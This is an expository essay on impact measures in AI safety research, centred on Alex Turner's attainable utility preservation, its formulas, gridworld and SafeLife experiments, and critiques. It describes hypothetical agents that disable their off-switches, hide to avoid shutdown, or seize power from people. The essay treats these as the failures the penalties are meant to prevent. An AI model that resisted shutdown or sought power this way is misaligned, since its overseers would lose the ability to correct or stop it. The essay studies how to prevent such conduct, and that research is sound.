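# Value-agnostic impact measures and Alex Turner's claim for attainable utility preservation

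## What it means for an impact measure to be value-agnostic

An impact measure is a quantity that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to discourage large effects beyond the agent's task. It is a safety device for agents with incomplete instructions. It would be most useful if it worked without any account of what people want, since designers need it because they lack a complete account. Starting in 2018, Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, argued that an impact measure can work this way and that his own method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), does.

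The standard example of a side effect is a broken vase. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described an agent whose objective is to cross a room. The direct path runs through a vase, so the agent breaks it, although it could have gone round. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the task did not call for it, and a reward for crossing the room does not penalise it. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a negative reward for knocking it over, as Dario Amodei and colleagues noted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). But the room may also hold a lamp, a cable and a sleeping dog, and nobody can list every bad effect in advance. A later AUP paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), likewise says that rewarding the task may be easy but penalising the many possible side effects is hard.

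Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general. Knocking over furniture is bad in many tasks, so one penalty might serve them all. They also expected side effects to be negative on average, because side effects disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. This argument uses human preferences only as a reason to expect the penalty to help, and the agent can compute the penalty without any information about them.

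Most of this work takes place in reinforcement learning, where an agent picks an action in each state of its environment and a reward function returns a number for that state and action. The function that designers write for the task is called the primary reward, and it is assumed to leave something out. For a given goal, the Q-value of an action measures how well the agent could do at that goal if it took the action now and then acted optimally. An agent has Q-values even for goals it is not pursuing. For example, a robot whose task is stacking pallets also has Q-values for sweeping the floor, and these drop if it breaks the broom. Turner calls this quantity attainable utility. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which he introduced AUP, he compared utility to the dollars he has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars he could get within a year if he acted optimally.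 The agent also has a do-nothing action, written ∅ and often called the no-op, which is the baseline for comparing its other actions.

### The requirement and Turner's reasons for it

Shortly before that post, Turner published a list of sixteen properties that a good impact measure should have. One is that the measure be value-agnostic, which he explained as objective and not value-laden. He quoted the definition in *Value-laden*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. A category is value-laden when it "passes through human goals and desires", so that an agent cannot reliably tell what falls under it without a lot of complicated information about those goals and how to apply them. A value-agnostic measure is therefore one that a machine can compute without any specification or learned model of what humans want.

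Arbital gives the example of a cancer cure that should have no important side effects. Probably nobody would mind if the cure raised the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, but people would mind a good deal if it raised serotonin by 5% and changed the patient's emotional state. The two changes are the same size, and which of them is important can't be determined from biochemistry alone. Arbital suggests counting every side effect, important or not. "Any impact" covers far more than people care about, but it may be much simpler to describe than "bad impact", just as a library of every possible book contains less information than a library of one book. Arbital's *Low impact* applies the idea to an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. A low-impact system would not use self-replicating nanotechnology that kept replicating after the job was done, because its impact would be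 unnecessarily large whatever anyone thinks of nanotechnology.

Turner's example of a value-agnostic measure is the portion of the initially accessible states that the agent can still reach. He contrasted this with a neural network that compares two states and outputs an amount of "bad change", which would not be value-agnostic.

Turner gave a strategic reason and a practical one for making impact measures value-agnostic. The strategic reason is that designers want an impact measure because they suspect that their attempt to give the agent the right values will fail. That attempt usually involves value learning, which means inferring what humans want from data such as their behaviour or feedback. If the impact penalty also depends on value learning, one mistake can corrupt both the agent's values and the penalty. An agent that has wrongly learned that nobody cares about vases will break them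 on its way across the room and receive no penalty. Turner allowed that a measure could rely only partly on a model of human preferences, but the model's error would then set a minimum for the measure's error.

Arbital's entry gives some reason to expect such errors. Programmers might train a system on the category "person" using rocks, shoes, cats and a few named people, and not think to include a cryonically suspended brain. The brain is more like a rock than a person on many natural metrics, so the learned category is likely to leave it out. Only someone who knew what people care about, and why, would see the mistake.

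The practical reason for making an impact measure value-agnostic is that a robust value-sensitive measure would already solve alignment. Suppose a function accurately measures how much harm any outcome does by human standards, with negative numbers for benefits. An agent that minimises this function does what people want, so its designers no longer need an impact penalty. Building the measure is therefore at least as hard as building an aligned agent.

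This second argument applies only to a measure that is accurate everywhere and distinguishes good changes from bad ones. A cruder penalty that includes a few human preferences might still be useful, even if it is far too rough to serve as a complete goal. Krakovna takes roughly that view. She thinks a useful measure probably has to contain some information about preferences, and she is unsure whether defining one is any easier than general value learning. She does see one advantage in defining it separately: a reward function with an explicit low-impact part would be easier to interpret. People might then notice a faulty penalty sooner. But the penalty would still fail if the model of values it depends on failed, so her reply does not answer Turner's strategic reason.

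### Goal-agnostic and value-neutral

Turner also lists "goal-agnostic", which concerns the primary reward. A measure is goal-agnostic if designers can combine it with any task and trade off impact against success in a principled, continuous way, for instance by having the agent maximise reward minus impact. The network that outputs "bad change" could be goal-agnostic, since a designer can subtract its output from any reward, but it would still not be value-agnostic. Some writers use "goal-agnostic" more loosely, either where Turner would say "value-agnostic" or to describe a trained model that has no preferences about the outside world.

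"Value-neutral" causes more trouble. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, used it in conversation with Krakovna for definitions of side effects that make no reference to what humans want, which is Turner's "value-agnostic". Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave it a different and more exact meaning. He calls an optimisation procedure value-neutral, relative to a set of objectives, if it does not tend to advantage some of them over others. If $f$ is a procedure that takes an objective $y$ and returns a policy, and $V_y$ is the expected future utility of a policy by the standard of $y$, his measure is

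$$\text{neutrality}(f,Y)=\text{stdev}\{V_y(f(y))-V_y(\text{no-op}) : y\in Y\}.$$

A low standard deviation means that the procedure helps every objective about equally. AUP instead averages the absolute changes, and this average can stay the same while the standard deviation changes. If a change raises the attainable utility of four goals by 0.5 each, the average absolute change is 0.5 and the standard deviation is zero, so the change is perfectly neutral but has a large impact. If it instead raises two of the goals by 0.5 and lowers the other two by 0.5, the average absolute change is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is also 0.5. Neutrality in Hubinger's sense depends on which objectives a procedure benefits, whereas whether a measure is value-agnostic depends on what information is used to compute it.

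### The AUP penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave AUP the form that most later discussion uses. The agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)}\cdot\text{Penalty}(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action under consideration and $R$ the primary reward. To compute the penalty, the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals. These are extra reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ that the agent never pursues. For each one, the agent compares its Q-value after the action with its Q-value after doing nothing, and adds up the differences:

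$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

Scale is usually the sum of the Q-values under inaction, $\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. It turns the penalty into a proportion, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten makes no difference. The parameter λ sets the penalty's weight, and Turner and colleagues read it loosely as the designer's estimate of how badly wrong $R$ might be. In their small grid environments, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so the penalty equals Scale and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. The agent never finishes if λ is above 1, and Turner and colleagues used a default of 0.67.

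No term in these equations refers to human preferences, and the auxiliary set is not assumed to contain the correct goal; in the experiments, it was drawn at random. The abilities the equations measure are also the agent's own. In 2018 Turner considered measuring changes in what humanity can attain, but found that complicated and used the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy. *Conservative Agency* keeps that choice, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) still cites as a limitation that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options.

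The comparison with ∅ does give the agent a little information about human interests. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a do-nothing baseline as typical of work on side effects, but the baseline can be set up in more than one way. If the agent compares the world with one in which it had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation. Turner and colleagues therefore have the agent compare acting with not acting afresh at every step. They acknowledge that any baseline assumes something about how the environment favours the correct goal. They assume that processes in the world, including people, keep responding to what the agent does. Turner said in a later episode of AXRP (2021) that choosing inaction as the baseline gives the agent "a little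 bit of information", namely that doing nothing would preserve its ability to do the right thing. This belief concerns the agent's situation and doesn't rank outcomes, so the penalty still meets the definition of value-agnostic. But the belief can be false, and Turner expected impact measures to have a lot of trouble where an agent must quickly make irreversible choices that depend on people's true goals.

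The penalty uses an absolute value, so it treats a gain in ability the same as an equal loss. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because people must remain able to correct the agent, even though nobody minds an agent that gets better at the correct goal. Suppose the agent predicts that someone will shut it down if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would raise its attainable utility for almost every goal, because it can achieve none of them once it is switched off. A measure that penalized only losses would not penalize hiding.

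Turner's 2018 post gives a numerical example of a similar case. The agent has three auxiliary goals and believes that a human is 95% likely to try to switch it off. Disabling the off-switch raises each attainable utility from 0.05 to 1, an average change of 0.95. Dividing this by a scaling unit of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.9. The primary goal can yield at most 1, so the penalty always outweighs the gain from disabling the switch. Shutting itself off would incur a penalty of 0.1, so the agent has no incentive to do that either. *Conservative Agency* tested whether agents would disable an off-switch in a small grid. A variant of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and so did relative reachability, an earlier measure by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises only losses in the agent's ability to reach states. The full version of AUP left the switch alone if it could plan several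 steps ahead. A simpler version without planning failed, because comparing single steps misses most of a delayed effect.

### The paint and the closet

Another example from the 2018 post shows the full arithmetic. An agent stands near a bucket of paint and a closet that it can enter but not leave. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the neighbouring square of floor, or enter the closet. Its primary goal is a painted floor. The auxiliary set has four goals in two opposed pairs: floor painted and floor not painted, agent in the closet and agent not in the closet. Each is worth 1 if achieved and 0 otherwise. The table gives the attainable utility of each goal after each first action.

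| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After painting | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not in the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent does nothing, it can still achieve all four goals. Painting rules out one of them, for an average change of 1/4. Entering the closet rules out two, for an average change of 1/2.

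The 2018 version of AUP divides this average by the product of an "impact unit" and a budget. The impact unit is the penalty for some minor reference action, such as making one paperclip, and the budget is the number of these units the agent may use. Here the unit is 0.5 and the budget is 1. Painting therefore earns 1 − (1/4)/0.5 = 0.5, entering the closet earns 0 − (1/2)/0.5 = −1, and doing nothing earns 0, so the agent paints the floor and then stops. The 2019 formula gives the same totals with λ = 2, because the penalties sum to 1 for painting and 2 for entering the closet, and Scale is 4.

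No step in the calculation involves a judgement about which outcome is bad, so the table would be the same whether the people in the building love painted floors or hate them. The measure penalizes painting because the agent can no longer get a clean floor afterwards. If the floor had started out painted and the agent could only strip it, the measure would penalize stripping by the same amount.

Because of the same indifference, the measure also penalizes the agent for doing its job. The penalty halves the agent's gain from painting, so the agent still paints even if the designers were wrong to ask for it. With a unit of 0.25, the gain would shrink to zero, and the agent would have no reason to paint even if the designers were right. Somebody has to choose the unit and the budget, and Turner wrote in 2018 that he saw no way, without bringing in values, to automatically find the lowest level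 of impact that is both workable and safe. Somebody also chose the four goals, and if the set had contained only the two about the closet, the agent would have received no penalty for spilling the paint.

### The checklist and its withdrawal

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner gave AUP a tick for all sixteen properties on his own list. A tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". "Value-agnostic" was one of eight properties he hoped to assert without controversy, and he gave no separate argument for it. As far as he knew, nobody had previously been sure that a measure could be agnostic about goals, values, representations and environments, the first four properties on the list.

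Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a penalty fixed at 1.01 for everything would meet every item on Turner's list of desiderata except the demand for a natural concept. If utilities never exceed 1, an agent under that penalty would have no reason to act. The list didn't require the agent to remain useful, and Shah doubted that a measure could easily be objective, safe and useful together. Turner came to think that people arguing over desiderata had different purposes for impact measures in mind, and that they needed to settle the purpose first. On 31 July 2020 he added a note to the list saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures, and referred readers to *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts he had written since.

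The note withdrew the method of grading but not the claim about values. Turner had already restated the case for AUP in a retrospective comment on the 2018 post, describing it as a penalty on an agent's pursuit of power. He maintained that this "doesn't require knowing anything about human values in particular".

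## Can randomly chosen goals stand in for human ones?

Turner's first argument starts from everyday experience: whatever helps or hurts your ability to do one thing tends to help or hurt your ability to do others. Turner and colleagues point out that if you go hiking, you can't reach the airport as quickly. On AXRP, Turner gave the extreme example of death, which ends all of a person's projects at once. The argument has three steps:

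1. An agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.
2. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will therefore usually preserve its ability to achieve the correct one.
3. The designers therefore don't need to know what the correct goal is.

In a factory, for example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. The goal the designers should have specified is probably one of these, so an agent that avoids spills for the sake of arbitrary goals protects that one too.

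An agent that remains able to do the right thing still has to be told what the right thing is. Turner and colleagues therefore treat specification as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers notice mistakes and supply a better one. AUP is supposed to stop mistakes in early rounds from ruining later rounds. Turner agreed on AXRP that this assumes people can correct the agent. Otherwise the agent would keep pursuing a modest version of the wrong goal indefinitely.

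Part of the argument has a proof. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the attainable utility of goal $R$ in state $s$, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent can reliably get from $s$ to $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli proved in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

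$$\left|V^*_R(s)-V^*_R(s')\right|\le\frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.97, an action that the agent can undo in two steps changes the attainable utility of any goal by at most 1.97, out of a possible 33.3. This bound applies to the correct goal even though nobody has identified it. But it is only informative about reversible changes, so it doesn't establish whether an irreversible change that ruins the correct goal will also affect the attainable utility of a handful of random goals. Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why it should, so the case rested on experiments.

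### Five gridworlds

*Conservative Agency* tested AUP in five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid and a limit of 20 steps. In Options, the direct path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, and the agent can't get it out. In Damage, a person paces across the path. Correction is the off-switch test, and Offset is the test with the vase on the conveyor belt. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

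An agent scored +1 for completing the task and −2 for causing the side effect, but it observed only the +1. Completing the task while causing the side effect scored −1, standing still scored 0, and completing the task without the side effect scored 1. In Correction, however, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best possible score was 0.

For each trial, Turner and colleagues generated new auxiliary goals, 30 by default. Each goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of the grid. Nothing in these goals specified that crates should stay out of corners or that people matter. A standard learning agent without a penalty pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the switch. Full AUP, planning nine steps ahead, got the best outcome in all five grids, and the version without planning failed only the off-switch test.

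The researchers also varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five were enough. They argued that if an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, they would have had to draw an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't have side effects".

That is a reasonable inference, but these grids favour it because they have only dozens of states, and Correction has about 19. Once the crate is stuck in the corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the crate is somewhere else. A random goal may well have its highest number on one of those states, so a few random goals are likely to reflect the loss. Relative reachability, which in effect uses one auxiliary goal for every state, also passed Options and Damage. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five grids if it used AUP's baseline and absolute-value penalty. Perhaps the random goals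 worked as a small sample of the states that the agent could still reach, in which case a larger world should need many more random goals.

A more direct test of the second step came three years later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, measured how well an agent does at a goal that it learns only after a delay. The agent acts for $t$ steps without knowing the goal $R$, then learns $R$ and pursues it optimally. Its score is

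$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i R(s_i)+\gamma^t V^*_R(s_t)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over the goals that the designers might turn out to have. With $t$ set to 10, the researchers compared an AUP agent with an unpenalised one on 1,000 random goals that neither had seen.

In Options, AUP did better on 78% of the goals, with an average lead of 15.59 on a scale where no goal can yield more than 250. In Damage, it did better on 49%, and the median difference was slightly negative. The researchers didn't know why the two grids differed. On the intended reward function, which includes a penalty of 2 for the side effect, AUP led by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. On the exact opposite of that function, it trailed by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage.

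The last result is good evidence that AUP didn't depend on what the designers wanted, because the agent stayed roughly as able to do the opposite. The Damage result fits poorly with the correlation argument, which says that AUP protects the correct goal *because* it protects arbitrary ones. In Damage, AUP kept the agent from bumping into the person but left it no better able to achieve a typical random goal.

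The formula also shows that random goals stand in for an ideal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which would give more weight to the goals that people are more likely to have. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in the 2022 paper that this distribution is also hard to specify. They thought existing methods were reasonably insensitive to it, and hoped that later theory would clarify this.

### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

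The larger test used SafeLife, a set of game levels for studying side effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) stated that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took up that research in 2020.

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it, and a small disturbance can spread far. Three of the four tasks reward the agent for making grey patterns in marked areas, and the fourth rewards it for removing red cells. The levels also contain green patterns, which the primary reward ignores. The side-effect score compares the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and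 disturbing a pattern typically adds about 4.

SafeLife levels have billions of states, so an agent could not realistically learn Q-values for a goal that gives each state its own random number. Instead, the agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used what it saw to train an encoder, a neural network that compressed each picture of the game to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for it and 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. One task took an extra million steps, and another split its training between two kinds of level. The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the primary reward alone.

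| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey patterns, easy levels | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Make grey patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Make grey patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

These results count against the idea that AUP merely samples states, because one goal can't cover billions of them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggests that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable utility of so many goals that almost any single goal is enough to detect the damage. This is the same correlation argument applied to a much larger environment.

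Other findings fit less well. AUP did poorly with four or eight auxiliary goals, although more goals had meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds. If each random goal is a noisy indicator of the correct one, an average over eight should be a better indicator than one alone. The researchers were surprised and had no explanation. AUP also learned faster than PPO once the penalty was introduced, and the researchers wondered whether the penalty was guiding the agent towards the task. If so, some of AUP's success might have had little to do with preserving abilities.

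The researchers also trained an agent with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, which is just as value-agnostic as AUP. This agent caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells and on the levels with more green cells, though it earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. AUP's main advantage over this penalty was therefore that it interfered less with the agent's task.

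The size of the reduction also depended on the levels. In separate runs on the easy levels with default settings, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, rather than 27.8%. The main experiments tested agents on the levels they had trained on, but AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO when every episode used a new level.

### Air molecules and the yellow wall

In 2019, before the SafeLife results came out, Krakovna questioned whether random goals would work outside toy environments. The first item on her list of concerns about impact measures was irrelevant factors. She expected that in the real world, random goals would mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules, which nobody cares about.

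Suppose a state records only whether a vase is whole or broken and whether a speck of dust is on the left or right of a shelf. A random goal assigns an independent number to each of the four combinations. Breaking the vase cuts the agent off from two of the four states, and so does irreversibly blowing the dust to the other side. On average, both actions reduce how well the agent can achieve a random goal by the same amount. A real room has one vase and an astronomical number of air molecules, so the penalty for crossing it would be practically the same whether or not the agent broke the vase. As Krakovna pointed out, a penalty that can't distinguish low impact from high impact will discourage both, so it can make the agent safer only by making it less useful.

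One remedy is to make the agent's perception coarser. An agent that can't detect air molecules will treat all their arrangements as the same state. But people care very much about poisonous gas, which can also be hard to detect. Krakovna thought it would be difficult to filter out the irrelevant factors automatically. Her objection applied only to random goals, and when Turner asked about an auxiliary set containing only the agent's own survival, she replied that the problem would not arise.

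Turner answered that in the real world, AUP's auxiliary goals would score the agent's observations rather than world states. A goal might use a random weighting of the pixels in the agent's camera image and add up the scores over time. One such goal might reward blue pixels. The gridworld version scores states only because the agent there observes the whole state.

Turner illustrated this with a choice between two actions. One leaves part of a wall painted yellow, with no known way to remove the paint in a reasonable time. The other ravages the surrounding environment. He argued that relative reachability would treat the paint as the bigger impact, whereas people would say the opposite. AUP with pixel goals would rank the two actions as people do, without being given any information about human values. Even if a goal gives yellow pixels a low score, the agent can look at another part of the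 room, so its attainable utility barely changes.

The reply works for air molecules, since a camera doesn't register them individually. But the agent can look away from a broken vase as easily as from a yellow wall, so breaking the vase may barely reduce its ability to achieve a goal defined over pixels. Painting the wall might also have covered a mural. Turner makes the penalty insensitive to small irreversible changes, which keeps it from penalizing irrelevant ones but risks missing some that people mind.

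Shah agreed that AUP would penalise ordinary irreversible actions, such as painting a wall, much less than relative reachability would. He explained that a goal usually concerns only a few aspects of the world. He added that relative reachability could get the same benefit by describing states with a few features, and he considered the switch from states to goals less fundamental than Turner did.

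After a discussion with Shah, Krakovna worked out when the choice of representation matters. A representation groups observations that the agent treats as the same state. She called it consistent with the true reward if it never groups situations that differ in true reward. Without this condition, one could put everything into a single state, and the measured impact would always be zero. She then asked when a measure gives the same values under every consistent representation.

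Her answer was that the auxiliary goals must be defined over the *coarsest* representation that is still consistent with the true reward. Suppose the true reward depends on whether there is a vase in the room but not on its colour. A goal defined over the coarsest representation can reward the presence of a vase, but it gives green and blue vases the same reward even if a finer representation later distinguishes them. A random goal defined over the finer representation can reward them differently, in which case the agent would be penalised for repainting a vase. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when the representation includes air molecules.

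Finding the coarsest consistent representation requires knowing which differences matter to the true reward. This is much less than a full account of human values, because it doesn't require knowing which outcomes are better. But it is still information about values, which random goals can't provide.

### What the experimenters supplied

Krakovna had suggested scaling impact measures up to something like Atari games, and SafeLife was roughly that kind of test. Whether it answers her objection depends on how much information about what mattered reached the agent through the experimenters' own choices.

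The researchers used the side-effect score for green cells to evaluate AUP but kept it out of the penalty. Other work on SafeLife used the game's side-effect signal in training. Wainwright and Eckersley used it to change the agent's reward, and *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes using it to train a separate safety agent. Those methods build in the information that green cells matter, which AUP did not have.

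The choice of λ is less clear-cut. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. That leaves the green cells alone but gets no work done, so somebody has to find a value in between. The researchers tuned their settings only on the easy levels, where AUP achieved its largest reduction, and then used them for all four tasks. Anyone who tunes a penalty by looking at the side effects is using their own view of which effects are bad.

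Turner and colleagues had suggested a procedure that requires less of the designer, who starts with a high λ and lowers it until the agent does its task. The designer then only has to recognise success at the task. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warned in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that lowering λ might take the agent straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely, which a designer who watched only the task would not notice.

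The encoder learned from random exploration without human labels, but its training still helped. The researchers also tried a random projection, which shrinks each picture and uses random weights to turn it into a number. When the task was to remove red cells, this version had the same side effects as PPO, so the penalty didn't help. It was also weaker than the encoder on the other tasks. It clearly succeeded only on levels where new cells appeared at random, cutting side effects by 48%. The encoder's advantage presumably came from regularities in the game. To compress a picture to one number, a network has to encode something that varies a lot, which in SafeLife is likely to be the arrangement of cells. This information about the environment happens to overlap with what the score measures.

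The format of the observations probably helped most. A gridworld state records the agent, the crate, the person and little else, nearly all of it put there for the test. SafeLife's observations include cells, walls, trees and crates, but no dust or heat. The experiments show that an uninformative goal can work once someone has described the world in suitable terms, but they don't test Krakovna's objection, which is about worlds that nobody has described this way. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own representation to predict better, and its designers would then lose control over how detailed that representation is.

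Designers can also choose auxiliary goals deliberately. Turner and colleagues speculated that when an agent sees only part of its environment, a few goals related to its work, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets, might be enough. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP as one of five components of an agent that accepts correction. His proofs don't require any particular auxiliary goals, but his main example, a working off-switch, is deliberately chosen. A separate, higher-priority component also protects the off-switch, so the framework doesn't depend on AUP for that.

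Daniel Filan raised the problem of representation with Turner on AXRP in 2021, suggesting that auxiliary goals should concern things like temperature and pressure rather than the position of every molecule. Turner preferred goals in the same format as the primary reward, which would probably divide the world into objects already. Filan then asked whether the part of human values that AUP needs is the right kinds of variables, or the right level of description. Turner said yes, at least for modest uses such as a robot that shouldn't break things.

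Designers have to write a primary reward anyway, so reusing its format for the auxiliary goals takes no extra work. But doing so brings back some of the dependence that Turner wanted to avoid. If the format can't represent poisonous gas, the auxiliary goals can't either, so the same omission weakens both the task and the penalty. Turner told Filan that with a much more powerful agent, the biggest loss would come from the AI taking power from people, not from broken vases.

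## Does limiting an agent's power protect what people want?

Turner built his second argument for AUP around that loss in his 2019–2020 series *Reframing Impact*. The argument from random goals concerns what the agent can still do, but a very capable agent could keep all its options while people lose theirs. Turner gives the example of a settlement that someone else seizes and fortifies. The new owner could still give the old owner what he wants, but nothing forces the new owner to do so. Turner therefore needed a reason to think that restraining an agent would protect people's own abilities, and he based it on power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

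### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for almost everyone, whatever their goals. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), he proposed that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". An optimal policy is the way of acting that earns the most reward in the long run.

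Turner's reasoning starts from competition between two imagined agents, Ogre and Giant, that each earn reward for their own power. Their reward functions are identical, but most things Ogre might want to do take resources, and Giant holds some of those resources, so Ogre gains by dethroning Giant. An agent that only wants paperclips doesn't want to rule for its own sake, but it harms people because they compete with it for resources and could switch it off.

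Turner breaks the conjecture into two claims:

1. As long as people keep control over the future, their long-term ability to get what they want stays reasonably high.
2. Realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control only if it wants power for its own goal.

Turner was fairly sure of the claim about motives, but he allowed exceptions to the conjecture as a whole. A reward function that values harming people leads to catastrophe directly, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could set off a nuclear war. He also left aside the harm that many separate AI systems might do together.

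The claim about control depends on what people value. For an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, one tied shoe is a catastrophe that no amount of power afterwards can repair. Turner argued that people are different because they have many sources of value. A bad event in one place doesn't stop them from making things better in another, so people with enough energy, time and competence can still build a good future. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what humans want, and anyone who relies on the measure to prevent catastrophe needs it to be true. The measure can still be value-agnostic, because the agent doesn't need the claim to compute a penalty.

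Turner inferred from the conjecture that if catastrophes come from seeking power, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. He imagined an agent built on this principle, which receives reward for its task minus a penalty for changes in its power. If told to make paperclips, it would not build lots of factories or copy itself. It would still earn reward for paperclips, so it would not stand idle and might make production a little more efficient. Turner wrote that its actions would preserve people's abilities "without even knowing who we are or what we want".

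The conjecture's wording is too weak to support this inference. In a comment on Turner's post, Joe Collman compared it to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen, which doesn't imply that they would tend to live if they had oxygen. He suggested a stronger wording, which he took to be what Turner meant: for goals that are not evil, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason.

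Turner's theorems support a different part of the argument, the claim that many goals reward gaining power. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he proved that in a range of situations most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open. He then extended the result to many non-optimal decision procedures. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and traces them in Turner's work. Turner's inference also requires that an agent which gains no power causes no catastrophe, and the theorems would not establish this even if they survived Thorstad's challenges.

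### Survival as a proxy for power

To turn the concept into a formula, Turner considered a single auxiliary goal, survival. Its reward is 1 at each step while the agent is on and 0 otherwise. The attainable utility of this goal is roughly how long the agent could keep itself running if it tried. Money, spare computers and control over the people near the off-switch would all increase that time, so AUP would penalise the agent for acquiring any of them.

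Turner suggested catching slow effects by comparing the agent's prospects after a week of waiting with its prospects after it acts and then waits a week. He thought this version penalised all the classic scenarios in which an AI causes a catastrophe by gaining power. He also pointed out that it used no information about human values, which was a large part of why AUP had excited him from the start.

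But an agent's measured ability to survive can stay the same while its real power grows. For instance, the agent could build a machine that limits it to its original lifespan whenever it tries to survive.

### Own-reward AUP

To repair the measure, Turner replaced the separate auxiliary goal with the agent's primary reward. An agent gains power to do better at its own goal, so he proposed penalising that improvement. He reasoned that the agent couldn't evade this measurement, as it could the one based on survival, because the measured goal is now the one it pursues. Designers write the primary reward themselves, so they can compute the penalty without guessing at anybody's values.

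After several adjustments, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ was

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)],\;0\right)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $s_a$ is the state that follows the action, $s_\varnothing$ is the state that follows inaction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The difference in the numerator is the gain in attainable primary reward. It leaves out reward that the agent collects immediately, so the agent can do its job without penalty as long as its future prospects stay the same. Evan Hubinger noted that this omission is safe only if collecting as much reward as possible in a single step is safe. The maximum with 0 removes the penalty for losses in attainable reward, because a cautious agent will often have to pass up opportunities.

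The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally. Turner divided by it because he expected the last gains in ability to be the dangerous ones. An agent might raise its attainable reward from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power from people, and the older scaling would barely penalize such a small gain.

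Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns no immediate reward whatever it does. Its best action leads to a state worth 10, and doing nothing leads to a state worth 8. Doing nothing for one step loses the agent 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 1.8 in value, so the best action carries a penalty of (2/1.8)λ, or about 1.1λ. A more modest action that leads to a state worth 9 carries half that penalty.

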